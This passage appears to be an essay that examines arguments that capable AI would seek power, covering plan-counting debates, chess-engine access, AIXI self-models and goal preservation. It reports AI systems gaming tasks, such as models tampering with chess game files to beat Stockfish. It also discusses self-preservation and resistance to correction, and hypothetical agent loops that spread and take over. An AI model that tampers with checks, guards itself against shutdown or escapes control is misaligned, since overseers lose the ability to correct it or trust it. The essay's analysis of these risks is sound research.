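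Some of the theorems avoid this objection because they don't rely on values the agent might have had. Tarsney's second definition gives a result for every expected-utility maximizer that isn't completely indifferent, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems apply to each agent that meets their conditions. Turner and Tadepalli's work suggests a partial answer for the theorems that do rely on such values. Developers build systems that people can point at many different goals, so some of the alternatives will be real instructions or training runs. The answer is only partial because people don't choose instructions by shuffling values at random.

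Training needs little information to overcome the counting argument. If shutdown is one of 1,024 outcomes that a goal is equally likely to favor, selecting a goal that favors shutdown takes 10 bits by Yudkowsky's measure. Any realistic training process uses far more information than that, but the theorems don't model training, so they don't show whether it would use the information to select such goals. Turner's 2026 essay counts the plans that would achieve a given goal instead of counting goals.

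## The version that places the danger in plans

Theorems that count goals don't show whether any actual agent has one of the dangerous goals. Rob Bensinger counts plans instead in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Bensinger thinks the danger comes from plans, meaning sequences of actions that push the world towards a state that is hard to reach, and that it is a mistake to trace it to something murky about agents or self-awareness. These actions can include thoughts and written answers.

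### A random plan that works

Bensinger imagines picking a plan at random from all the plans that could be written in some formal language, such as a programming language, with shorter plans more likely to be picked. We know only that carrying out the plan would achieve some technological goal far beyond present human ability, such as inventing fast whole-brain emulation. This means simulating a human brain on a computer in enough detail that the simulation thinks. He claims that pressing a button to carry out the plan would very probably kill everyone.

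Bensinger accepts that some plans for reaching very hard goals are safe, but he thinks the vast majority are not, for three reasons. First, such goals are so hard that reaching them usually requires knowledge and technology that could do many other dangerous things. Second, a plan is more likely to succeed if it includes steps for gathering resources and removing threats, almost regardless of what it is for. Third, human bodies and the food, water, air and sunlight we need are resources, and humans are potential threats because they could build a rival AI with a different plan.

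The first reason shows only that a successful plan would create the ability to do harm. Inferring that harm would follow is the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake, so the argument also needs the other two reasons.

Bensinger wrote *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023) after the philosopher David Chalmers asked for explicit premises. It explains why the earlier essay doesn't discuss goals. His argument applies to any system that steers towards outcomes, even if it has no single goal, stable goal or model of itself. People could even be part of the system, passing messages between its components without understanding the result. For the same reason, he doesn't think we would be safe if an AI only recommended plans and people carried them out.

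Readers challenged the weighting by length in the comments on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. One objected that a plan with full instructions for taking over the world might easily be longer than a plan without them, so the weighting could favor safe plans. A common weighting halves a plan's weight for every extra bit. Suppose a safe plan works 30% of the time, and adding ten bits of instructions for seizing resources raises this to 90%. The longer plan is three times as likely to work but has only 1/1,024 of the weight. If we draw one of these two plans and it works, it is still about 340 times as likely to be the safe one.

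But there may be many ways to write those ten bits. If all 1,024 versions worked 90% of the time, they would together be three times as likely as the safe plan. If about a third of them worked that well, they would together be as likely as the safe plan. Bensinger doesn't estimate how many would, so his three reasons don't show which kind of plan is more common.

Another reader suspects that the shortest successful plans would be something like "run this short program, then do what it tells you", where the program creates a powerful AI. This reader finds the argument mostly circular, because the danger would come from the AI that the plan builds. Bensinger replies that this just adds a step to the explanation of how a random plan destroys the world. But the added step matters, because whether the new AI harms people depends on what it pursues, and counting plans was meant to show the danger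 without having to know that.

Bensinger claims that current machine learning is on track to produce things more like random plans than like the plans of a civilization of human geniuses. He doesn't believe that developers literally draw plans at random, and he says neither comparison is a particularly good approximation. He thinks everyday plans seem safe because they are weak, or because they come from human brains, which have a great deal in common.

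Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, replies that any learning process, including human learning, can be described as a random draw from some distribution, so anyone making the argument has to specify the distribution and show how it differs from ours. Another reader thinks it is enough that the two differ at all. Pope answers that people also differ in how they learn without all wanting incompatible things, and that training on human writing makes networks learn in somewhat human ways. A third reader suggests Bensinger instead say that human plans have features that come from our biology and culture, and that AI plans will lack them. This version is clearer, but it depends on how AI systems work, so it no longer places the danger in the task alone.

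### A text predictor that proposes an agent

A writer who posts as Veedrac makes a similar case without random sampling in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022). In Veedrac's story, a developer builds an extremely good text predictor and checks that it lacks the features that usually worry people. The predictor has no wants, no memory between runs and no concept of itself as a particular machine. It can't reason for longer than the equivalent of about ten seconds of human thought.

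The developer asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the developer asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that would query the model for a list of ideas, query it again for code to carry out each one, and then run the code. The program is a simple agent because it has a goal and tries things to achieve it. The model did not have the goal of creating an agent. It wrote the program because its training had made it good at answering questions, and the program was a good answer to this one.

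The developer reads the program and decides not to run it. Veedrac imagines what might have happened if the developer had run it. The program might have crashed or placed far too many orders. Or one run of the model might have generated suggestions for fixing the poor coordination between the pieces. In this last case, the programs rewrite themselves and spread across the developer's computers, until one group starts storing its results in a database, pulls ahead and shuts down the rest, all without the underlying model getting any smarter.

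Running a language model in a loop is now a common way to build an agent, so the first half of the story is realistic. The second half assumes that a loop around an unchanging model could keep improving until it threatened everyone. Veedrac describes how this might happen but gives little reason to think it would, and one commenter found the post more like a story than an argument.

Veedrac uses "optimality" to mean how close something comes to the best possible answer. A nuclear weapon has a lot of optimality without being an agent, while a dog is an agent but isn't very dangerous. Agents are an effective way to use what optimality makes available. If the developer forbids the model to call itself, the model suggests calling a different one. If the developer asks only for advice about a paperclip factory, the model helps to invent self-replicating machines that somebody could turn into a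 weapon. If the developer sticks to existing technology, the model improves computers so much that somebody else builds a deadly AI.

Commenters on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* questioned whether highly optimized results are usually dangerous. If you ask for the length of a piece of wood to the nearest atom, you get a harmless number. Veedrac replied that this is safe because the answer can only be a number, which leaves little room for optimality. A baseball optimized hard enough for speed would end the world, but a dumpling optimized to weigh exactly one kilogram would not. So even on Veedrac's account, the danger depends partly on the request and the form the answer can take.

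One commenter summarizes the post as claiming that agency and optimization power are independent, and Veedrac calls this a reasonable takeaway. Another commenter says the claim is clearly false on any reasonable definition of the two terms. This commenter argues that plans rarely go exactly as expected, so a system has to keep thinking while it carries them out, and planning therefore can't be treated as a separate ability that finishes before agency begins. Veedrac answers that the system in the story does choose its actions one at a time, but that thinking of a good next action is still different from taking it.

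Veedrac is right that the two are different, but they are connected. A system that sees the result of each action before suggesting the next can achieve things that a system writing a complete plan in advance can't. *Agents are dangerous* points to the reverse connection, that agents can give themselves more optimization power. The story has both connections, since the loop becomes powerful only once it can act, observe and rewrite itself. Veedrac also accepts that it would be harder to leave the program alone if an intelligent agent were trying to get someone to run it.

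### How a system picks its plan

Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems and is now at Google DeepMind, replied to Bensinger in January 2026. He argues that Bensinger uses the term "instrumental convergence" for a different claim. Instrumental convergence is about most goals, while Bensinger's claim, which Turner calls "success-conditioned convergence", is that most plans that achieve a given hard goal are dangerous.

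Either claim can be true without the other. Suppose 1,000 plans would probably achieve a goal, and the most reliable one is a takeover while the other 999 are harmless. If most goals are like this, an AI that always picks the most reliable plan will seek power for most goals, even though most successful plans are safe. If instead the most reliable plan is harmless and the other 999 are takeovers, the same AI will behave well, even though most successful plans are dangerous.

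Turner argues that both claims depend on an assumption about the AI's selection rule, which is whatever determines the plan it picks from those available. He gives the example of a person who has a few minutes in a long hallway. There are apples behind a one-way door at one end and bananas behind a one-way door at the other. The person can't eat both, whatever their mind is like, but the hallway doesn't determine which door they will choose, or whether they will choose either.

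Bensinger's thought experiment has a selection rule too: draw plans at random, favor short ones and discard any that fail. An AI with a strong aversion to lying would select plans by a different rule and end up with different ones. Turner therefore rejects the idea that the danger lies simply in the set of possible plans.

What the world does determine is how much success an AI has to give up to be safe. Turner calls this the alignment tax:

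cost of safety = best chance of success with any plan − best chance of success with dangerous plans excluded

Some tasks can't be done safely, such as Turner's example of torturing everyone forever, and there the danger does lie in the task. For other tasks, a safe plan works as well as any, so nothing is lost by excluding the dangerous ones. Bensinger's argument is about the tasks in between, where safe plans exist but work less well. How much less well they work is a fact about the world, but whether the AI accepts that loss depends on the AI.

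### Ten plans and three selection rules

Suppose ten plans could achieve a goal. Nine are dangerous and each have a 90% chance of achieving it, while the safe one has a 70% chance. For simplicity, assume a dangerous plan harms people whether or not it achieves the goal.

| Selection rule | Chance of harm | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Pick any of the ten at random | 90% | 88% |
| Pick a plan with the highest chance of success | 100% | 90% |
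| Exclude dangerous plans, then pick the best of the rest | 0% | 70% |

The plans are the same in each row, but the chance of harm ranges from zero to certainty. Safety requires giving up 20 percentage points, from 90% to 70%. An AI that follows the third rule accepts this loss, while one that follows the second does not.

We can infer little about whether a plan was dangerous from its success unless we also know the rule. Under the first rule, success raises the chance that the plan was dangerous from 90% to about 92%, because dangerous plans work more often. Under the third, the chance stays at zero.

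The first two rules are also dangerous for different reasons. The number of dangerous plans matters when an AI picks at random, but not when it picks the most reliable plan. If the safe plan had a 91% chance of success, an AI following the second rule would pick it and nobody would come to harm, although nine of the ten plans would still be dangerous. Bensinger's claim that seizing resources makes success more likely is therefore more relevant to a strong optimizer than his claim about the vast majority of plans.

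### When counting is a good explanation

A commenter on Turner's essay replies that a fact about the set of possibilities can still be the right first explanation, even if a selection rule always plays some part. In the commenter's example, two equal containers of gas are connected by an open sliding door, and someone about to close the door wants more than 55% of the gas particles on the left. They will fail, and the basic explanation is that very few arrangements of the particles have so many on one side. In principle, a device could track every particle and move the door fast enough to let particles through in only one direction, but this possibility doesn't make the explanation a bad one.

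The explanation gets better as the number of particles grows. If each particle is equally likely to be on either side, the chance of having more than 55% on the left is about 14% with 100 particles, but only about one in 10²³ with 10,000. A container of ordinary gas has far more particles than that.

The commenter claims only that Turner hasn't shown that AI is unlike the gas. Even if a safe selection rule is possible, the systems people build may not have one. Turner disagrees somewhat, maintaining that it is wrong to blame the set of programs rather than the way we generate programs from it. He adds that how much the AI's psychology matters will depend on the task and its alignment tax.

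Both have a point, as the ten-plan example can show. Suppose developers use a filter that misses each dangerous plan 10% of the time, independently of the others, and the AI picks the most reliable plan that gets through. With nine dangerous plans, there is a 61% chance that at least one gets through, in which case the AI picks a dangerous plan over the safe one. With 90 dangerous plans, the chance is over 99.9%. Cutting the miss rate to 1% lowers these figures to about 9% and 60%. The number of dangerous plans can therefore matter a great deal even when selection is far from random, which supports Bensinger's argument, but how much it matters depends on the filter, which supports Turner's.

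The mistakes of real filters are correlated. A filter that recognizes one plan to steal computing power will probably recognize many similar ones, so the number of kinds of dangerous plan may matter more than the number of plans. Human review is also part of the selection rule. One of Bensinger's commenters points out that people have carried out many ambitious plans without killing everyone, and that the builders of the atomic bomb checked beforehand that it wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. This is some evidence that review works for plans people can understand, but weaker evidence that it works for plans they can't.

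To show that AI resembles the gas, a defender would have to specify a measure over plans that matches what trained systems produce, and show that most successful plans are dangerous under that measure. They would then have to show that training and review leave too many of the dangerous plans in place. For a system that picks the most reliable plan, it would be enough to show that this plan is usually dangerous and that developers haven't made the system choose a safer but less reliable one.

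One reader of Bensinger's essay cites research that bears on the first part. It concerns gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, which adjusts a network in small steps to reduce its errors. Networks trained this way are similar to those you would get by drawing networks at random until one did well on the training data. This doesn't directly support Bensinger, because the draw is over networks, not over plans in a formal language. The draw also covers only networks that do well in training, and developers can choose training data that penalizes dangerous plans.

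Bensinger answers that developers can't give an AI real examples of killing people to train against, and that scientific work beyond human ability would be unlike anything in its training. A network could therefore do well on every training example and still propose something lethal when asked for whole-brain emulation. That is possible, but whether it would happen depends on how training carries over to much harder tasks, and we can't learn that by counting plans.

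Bensinger also argues that making a system pursue outcomes less intensely would often slow it down unacceptably, and that a mild optimizer might build a stronger one to do its work. Turner doesn't deny that developers might choose success over safety because it is more profitable, but he regards this as an argument about competition and AI psychology. He suggests replacing Bensinger's claim with the weaker conjecture that optimizing hard for success tends by default to produce selection rules that pick dangerous plans, largely because there are so many of them. He considers this a valid conjecture but doesn't try to prove it.

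## The assumption of access to the world

Chess engines are a problem for Omohundro's argument about the chess robot. A commenter in an early discussion of the argument on the online forum LessWrong pointed out that chess programs play better than any human and have a simple goal, yet show none of the drives, and wouldn't show them even with infinite computing power. Both claims are correct because of how an engine chooses its moves.

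### Inside a chess engine

A typical chess engine stores which piece stands on which square, whose turn it is, and a few details such as who can still castle. It lists the legal moves, works out the position each would produce, lists the opponent's legal replies, and so on, building a tree of positions. It estimates how good the positions at the ends of the tree are, then works backwards from these estimates, assuming each side picks the best move for itself.

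Suppose the engine is comparing two moves, and the opponent has two replies to each. After the first move, the replies lead to positions worth +3 and −5 to the engine. After the second, they lead to +1 and 0. The opponent will pick the reply that is worse for the engine, so the moves are worth −5 and 0, and the engine plays the second. With 35 legal moves in each position, looking two moves ahead for each side produces about 1.5 million final positions, so real engines skip branches that can't change the result.

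More computing power lets the engine search a deeper tree. With unlimited computing power, it could follow every line to the end of the game and play perfectly, but every entry in the tree would still be a chess position. No branch represents the engine running on more processors, its owner unplugging it, or the engine guarding the plug, so the search never compares these events with a checkmate.

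One commenter in the LessWrong discussion replied that Omohundro's "sufficiently powerful" should mean generally intelligent, which chess programs are not. This defends his argument by changing what strength means. A chess engine finds winning lines that random play would almost never find, so it is a strong optimizer by Yudkowsky's measure. Another commenter thought the important difference was architecture rather than goals, because a system that can sense and think about more is more likely to find unintended routes to its goal. This seems right, but a system can sense and think about much of the world without being able to affect it.

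### Three kinds of access

"Access to the world" can refer to three different properties of a system:

- *What its model covers*: the things it can represent and make predictions about.
- *What its outputs can affect*: the things that change depending on what it does.
- *What its target refers to*: the things that determine how well it has done.

For a chess engine, all three stop at the board. The table shows what happens when some of them extend further.

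| System | Model covers | Outputs affect | Target refers to | Could the drives arise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | The board | The board | The board | No |
| Engine that moves a robot arm | The board | The room | The board | No, but accidents could happen |
| Language model that can only send moves | Much of the world | The board | The result of the game | It could see the reasons for them but has almost no way to act on them |
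| Agent that can operate a computer | Much of the world | The computer and whatever it connects to | A win by legal moves | Yes |
| The same agent | Much of the world | The computer and whatever it connects to | A record that shows a win | Yes, and it also has a reason to tamper with the record |

The robot arm might hit somebody's hand, but the engine can't plan this because its search tree still contains only board positions. Harm as a side effect therefore requires outputs that can affect people, and the drives also require a model of more than the board.

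*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is an example of the third row. It had language models play chess against each other without any tools. On each turn, a model received the position and the moves so far and replied with one move. If the move was illegal, the software reported this and let the model try again. After four failed attempts, the model lost the game. These models can describe computers, electricity and cheating, but that knowledge gave them no way to change the board illegally. *Winning at All Cost* (2025) restricts outputs even further. It describes a game of tic-tac-toe and the files that run it, then asks a model what it would do. The files don't exist, so the model's answer can show a willingness to tamper but can't change anything.

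The last two rows show that confining the target to the game doesn't prevent the drives. An agent whose target is the record could alter it, like the chess robot with its register of wins. Suppose instead that the target is a win by legal moves, and that the agent has a 1% chance of beating a much stronger opponent, or 5% if it first takes over more processors. The agent then has a reason to take them. The objection that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the game therefore holds for programs whose models and outputs are also confined to the game, but not for an agent that can operate a computer.

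A system can behave as if it had a drive without representing the reason for it. Bees presumably know nothing about winter, but they store honey for it because natural selection favored colonies that did. Similarly, a system that learns by trial and error in the world can pick up habits whose success depends on things it doesn't represent. We therefore have to ask what affected a system's training as well as what its model covers. An engine that learns only by playing against itself gets no feedback from outside the game.

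### Agents that tampered with the game

In early 2025, Palisade Research, an organization that studies risks from AI, tested what language models do in a chess game when they can reach the system that runs it. It asked seven models to beat Stockfish, one of the world's strongest chess engines. According to TIME, Stockfish was a much better player than any of the models, so the task seemed impossible. The models worked out each move in a text box, which let the researchers read some of their reasoning. The researchers ran hundreds of trials with each model and counted how often it tried to tamper with the game.

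OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper in 37% of trials and succeeded in 6%. DeepSeek R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. The other five models never tried without a hint from the researchers. These included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which tried when given a hint, and OpenAI's newer o1 and o3-mini, which did not tamper at all.

Stockfish was the strongest chess player in the experiment, but only the weaker players could win by means other than playing chess. How well a system optimizes within a game is therefore weak evidence of what it will do outside the game.

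The exact rates are less reliable. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told TIME to treat them as approximate because developers change their models without telling users. In preliminary tests, o1-preview tampered more often. Its rate later fell, possibly because OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, and the researchers left the preliminary results out. Heavy demand for R1 also reduced its thinking time, so the study probably underestimates its success rate. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), which summarizes the study, also lists OpenAI's o3 among the models that tampered. The same model took part in *Game Arena*, where it could only send moves.

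The researchers suspected that training was partly responsible, since o1-preview and R1 were among the first language models to undergo large-scale reinforcement learning. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) found some support for this outside chess. They compared four pairs of models, before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, in eight settings where a model could score well by doing something its users didn't want. The training increased the rate of such behavior by 32% to 170%. Such training can't be the whole explanation, though, because o1 and o3-mini are also reasoning models.

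Readers of Palisade's study disagreed about whether the models had cheated. Some argued that the instructions were ambiguous and that changing a game's files is acceptable in many ordinary situations. Others replied that the models know the rules of chess. In one trial, o1-preview reasoned that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". The study shows that a model with access to the game's files can find ways to win that no chess engine would search for. But if the instructions were unclear, it is weaker evidence that the models were disregarding what people wanted.

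A later experiment suggests that the wording of the instructions matters a great deal. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) repeated another group's chess test, in which agents could get help from a chess engine. The original instructions told the agents that the test measured their ability to beat the best chess algorithms. GPT-6 Astra used the engine in 90% of its 20 games and Claude Fable 5.1 in 30%. When the instructions mentioned "chess ability with other players" instead, the rates fell to 15% and 0%, though the agents had the same access to the engine. Phan and colleagues think the original wording confused the agents by setting an obviously impossible task, since no agent can beat a top engine by its own play.

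They also built chess and Go tasks in which agents started from a favorable position against another language model and could plausibly win honestly. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro never tried to get help from an engine, while Gemini 3.8 Flash tried in 93% of games and Grok 4.7 in all of them. When Phan and colleagues replaced the developer's own agent software with a general-purpose alternative, the rate rose from 0% to 26% for Claude Opus 5 and fell from 31% to 14% for Kimi K3. Access makes tampering possible, but whether an agent tampers depends on the agent and its instructions.

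### Systems built to answer questions

If access makes strong optimization dangerous, one solution is to build systems that only give answers. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed building "tools" instead of agents. His example was Google Maps, which displays a route and lets the driver decide whether to take it. Yudkowsky replied that a system choosing among vast numbers of plans needs some standard for deciding which to display, and that people couldn't check all the consequences of a plan they couldn't devise themselves. In 2016, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents would also outcompete tools, partly because agents can choose what to compute and which data to collect.

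A more developed proposal is "Scientist AI", from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI needs three things to cause a loss of human control: intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the range of actions open to it). A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has no affordances. A chess program is goal-directed, because it selects moves in order to win, but its knowledge and actions are limited to chess.

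Scientist AI would understand the world broadly but have no goals. One part would generate possible explanations of the data, and another would use them to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. Its only actions would be these estimates. Bengio and colleagues accept that even an AI in a sealed computer can influence the world through the people who operate it, so besides limiting the system's outputs, they require that it not choose its answers for their effects.

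This is necessary because forecasts can affect what they predict. Suppose a trusted system forecasts whether a bank will fail. A forecast of 95% would lead customers to withdraw their money, causing the bank to fail, while a forecast of 5% would keep them calm and the bank would survive. Either forecast would look accurate afterwards, so a system that learned from such results could start steering events towards whatever was easiest to predict. Scientist AI could instead forecast what would happen if its forecast had no influence.

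By July 2026 the proposal had a formal safety argument. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, would convert most training text into records of who said what. "This author wrote that X" can be true even if X is false, and the system estimates the probability of X separately. A passage in which somebody begs to stay alive is then evidence about that person, not something for the system to imitate. Training also never rewards a prediction for what happens after its release. Under certain assumptions, they prove a limit on the risk that training produces a dangerous predictor:

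chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

To define R, they group randomly initialized predictors by performance on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. They argue that R is tiny because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, which would rarely happen by accident.

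This is a counting argument for safety, and it has the same weakness as the counting arguments for danger, since training doesn't draw systems at random. C has to account for the difference. Bengio and colleagues argue that C is probably small because training never rewards consequences. This is plausible, but developers would need evidence about C for an actual training process before relying on the limit. The design is also incomplete, since the paper lists what converting the training text must achieve but doesn't give a finished method. The proof doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data, or agents that people build around the predictor.

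### When people supply the access

People can turn a system that only answers questions into part of an agent. Bengio and colleagues describe a user who repeatedly asks Scientist AI what to do next, carries out the answer and reports what happened, which creates a loop much like the one in Veedrac's story. Even a single round can be enough. If somebody asks an honest predictor how likely each of several plans is to succeed and carries out the one with the best odds, the user and the predictor together follow the rule of picking the most reliable plan, whether or not it is safe.

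The proposed remedy is to ask the predictor about harm as well as success. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to install a software patch. The predictor estimates the likely consequences, and separate software allows the patch only if those consequences fall within set safety limits. Bengio and colleagues add that the predictor must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. This is a good use for an honest predictor, but it works only if people install the check and keep it when it blocks something they want.

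People may also give a system more access because that makes it more useful. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter expected that if a superintelligent chess program existed, people would find other uses for it. Something similar has happened with language models, which began by producing text and now operate computers. The leading AI companies are trying to build general agents that can do almost any task a person can.

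Even very limited outputs can matter when people rely on them. In one setting that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built, a model tells a user whether to read or ignore each email. One email recommends replacing the model with a better assistant, so the model's choice between two words can determine whether the user learns about that assistant. The test measures whether the model says to ignore this email more often than one about replacing a different product.

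The chess-engine objection therefore refutes the claim that strong optimization is dangerous regardless of access, but it is little reassurance about general agents. Developers give these agents access on purpose, because an assistant that arranges meetings, for example, would be of little use if it couldn't send emails. Withholding access is still practical for narrow jobs, such as analyzing chess games. Bengio and colleagues suggest limiting a specialized agent to actions within its own field, such as driving a car or running equipment for drug discovery.

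## The assumption of a self-model

An agent can have wide access to the world and still have no reason to protect itself. According to *Convergent strategies of self-modification*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, an agent acquires subgoals about its own code once it understands that it has code and that the code affects its goals.

Suppose a machine makes 1,000 paperclips a day, and its operator plans to press a stop button halfway through the day. If the machine's model of the world leaves out the fact that the button switches off the computer issuing its commands, the machine forecasts 1,000 paperclips whether or not anyone presses the button, so it expects no gain from blocking the button. If the model includes that fact, the machine forecasts only 500 paperclips if someone presses the button, so it expects to gain 500 by blocking it. The machine has the same target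 and searches equally hard in both cases.

### How AIXI chooses

The usual test case is AIXI, an idealized agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI is designed to earn as much reward as possible across all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more. It chooses each action as follows:

1. It considers every computer program that could be generating its experience. Each program takes AIXI's actions as inputs and returns observations and rewards.
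2. It discards the programs that don't fit what has happened so far.
3. It weights each remaining program by 2^(−length), so every extra bit of length halves the weight.
4. It works out how much future reward each action would bring under each program, assuming that it keeps choosing well afterwards. It averages these totals by weight and takes the best action.

Suppose two programs remain, one of 10 bits and one of 12, so the shorter has four times the weight, 0.8 to 0.2. Going left earns 3 under the shorter program and 0 under the longer, for an average of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. Going right earns 2 under the shorter and 10 under the longer, for an average of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6, so AIXI goes right. No real computer could do this for every program, so AIXI is only a theoretical standard.

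Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think she is part of the game. Every program that AIXI considers likewise receives AIXI's actions from outside. Such a program can describe a computer on a desk, but not an event on the desk that changes how AIXI picks its next action. There is also a mathematical obstacle, because AIXI considers only worlds that programs can generate, and no program can perform AIXI's calculation. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that these worlds therefore exclude any that contain another AIXI.

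Yudkowsky concluded that AIXI would at some point drop an anvil on its own head "just to see what happens", a difficulty now called the *Anvil Problem*. He made the same claim about AIXItl, a version with limits on running time and program length. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, agree that neither AIXI nor AIXItl can predict changes to its own code, even in principle. They add that an agent may take great risks if it doesn't recognize that something could alter its memory or processor.

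It is less certain that AIXI would drop the anvil. Suppose engineers sometimes tap its case with a hammer, and its reward falls each time. Short programs that fit this record will probably predict a bigger loss from a harder blow, so AIXI could learn to avoid anvils without representing the case as its own. Similarly, people who believed their minds were immaterial still got out of the way of falling rocks. But a machine could not learn this way if it had never suffered minor damage.

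### Death as the end of rewards

AIXI can represent one aspect of death. Some of the programs it considers stop producing output, after which it would receive no more observations or rewards and take no more actions. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) treats this as death. The probabilities that AIXI assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1, and the paper interprets the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it will die at that step. If the probabilities add up to 0.97, for example, the estimate is 3%.

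They prove that such an agent behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0. An agent that knows its environment therefore avoids certain death if its rewards are never negative and it still has something to gain. If all its rewards are negative, it seeks death. Suppose an agent can either die now or continue for ten steps at a reward of 0.6 each:

- *Original rewards*: continuing earns 10 × 0.6 = 6 and dying earns 0, so the agent continues.
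- *Every reward lowered by 1*: continuing earns 10 × (0.6 − 1) = −4 and dying earns 0, so the agent dies.

Subtracting a constant usually doesn't change the agent's choice, because every option loses the same amount. Here, continuing loses 10 points and dying loses none, because a dead agent receives no rewards to subtract from. If the designers represented death as ten steps with a reward of 0 each and subtracted the constant from those too, dying would also lose 10 points and the agent would continue.

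Self-preservation in this model therefore depends on where the designers put zero on the reward scale. Martin and colleagues suggest using this as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became competent enough to find a way to do so, and nobody would have to specify in advance what counts as too competent. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would be dangerous too.

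AIXI's estimate of its risk of dying also shrinks as it survives, even if the real risk stays the same. Suppose it starts by assigning equal probability to a safe world and to one that has a 10% chance of killing it at each step. After it survives 20 steps, the probability it assigns to the dangerous world falls to about 11%, and its estimate of the risk at the next step falls to about 1%. If the world is the dangerous one, the risk is still 10%. Only its death could count as evidence for the dangerous world, and it can't learn from that. The estimate falls only for risks the agent takes, so an agent that never jumps off a cliff can go on expecting that jumping would kill it.

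A person who survives 20 rounds of a dangerous game can correct for this by checking what happened to the other players. An agent can do the same only if it recognizes that other machines are like itself, which takes at least a crude self-model.

A self-model wouldn't remove every danger, because exploration is risky too. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider agents guaranteed to approach the best possible behavior in any computable environment. They prove, under an assumption about the true environment, that such an agent will end up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. The agent must keep trying things to have that guarantee, and some of them may be traps.

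### Agents that the world can rewrite

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) puts the code of AIXI-like agents inside the world, where other things can read and overwrite it. It also gives each agent a "delusion box", which stands for any means by which the agent could alter its own inputs.

An agent that seeks reward will set the box to show the maximum reward at every step. If its code is safe, it will do this by the time its confidence that the box exists passes 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward it would get honestly. If r is 0.5, this threshold is about 67%. Once the box is running, the agent can lose reward only if something overwrites its code. Ring and Orseau argue that the best agent of this kind therefore behaves exactly like one whose only purpose is to keep its code intact. Their argument is informal and covers a simple case, in which the only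 alternative to the agent's present code is a "simpleton" program that always does the same thing, but they expect the conclusion to hold more widely.

They consider three other targets. An agent that wants to reach a goal might first make itself safe by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats, and then use the box to make the goal look achieved. An agent that wants to predict its inputs correctly can use the box to make them predictable, but then it can't see danger coming. An agent that wants knowledge has no use for made-up inputs, but it still guards its code, because it must stay intelligent to keep learning. If the agent can foresee changes to its code, all four targets give it some reason to protect that code, as instrumental convergence predicts.

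### When an agent preserves its goal

An agent that guards its code against others might still change its own goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines when it would. In the paper's example, a generally intelligent chess player submits its moves as text, and a bug lets it submit a command that replaces its goal with one that gives every outcome the highest possible score. Suppose it has ten games left and will win six if it keeps its goal, but none if it stops caring about chess. The table shows how three kinds of agent would score keeping the goal and replacing it.

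| Agent | Which goal it uses to judge the future | Whether it foresees playing differently after the change | Score for keeping the goal | Score for changing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Makes no difference | 6 | 10 | Changes it |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | No | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Yes | 6 | 0 | Keeps it |

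Everitt and colleagues prove general versions of all three results. A realistic agent may still modify itself, for instance to run faster, but only in ways that leave its choices just as good by its original goal. Omohundro's claim that agents will protect their goals therefore holds under two conditions: the agent must foresee what a change would do, and it must judge the change by its present goal. Greater intelligence should help with the first condition. The second depends on how the agent evaluates the future, and the proofs give no reason to think that intelligence alone would make an agent meet it.

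An agent that fails these conditions isn't necessarily safe. An ignorant agent may damage itself by accident. A hedonistic one may end up caring only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score, or it might not mind being shut down. A realistic agent will resist correction if its designers gave it the wrong goal. The proofs assume that each agent already knows which actions would modify it, but a real system would have to learn this. They also don't rule out tampering with the program that reports who won.

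### What a realistic self-model requires

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems, contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Alexei can keep the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy is smaller than her world, so she can't store a complete model of it. She has no clear inputs and outputs, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. She can improve herself, but she needs a way to tell whether an improved version would still have her goals. She might also start a process to help with part of a task, such as making money, and find that it pursues that part at the expense of the rest.

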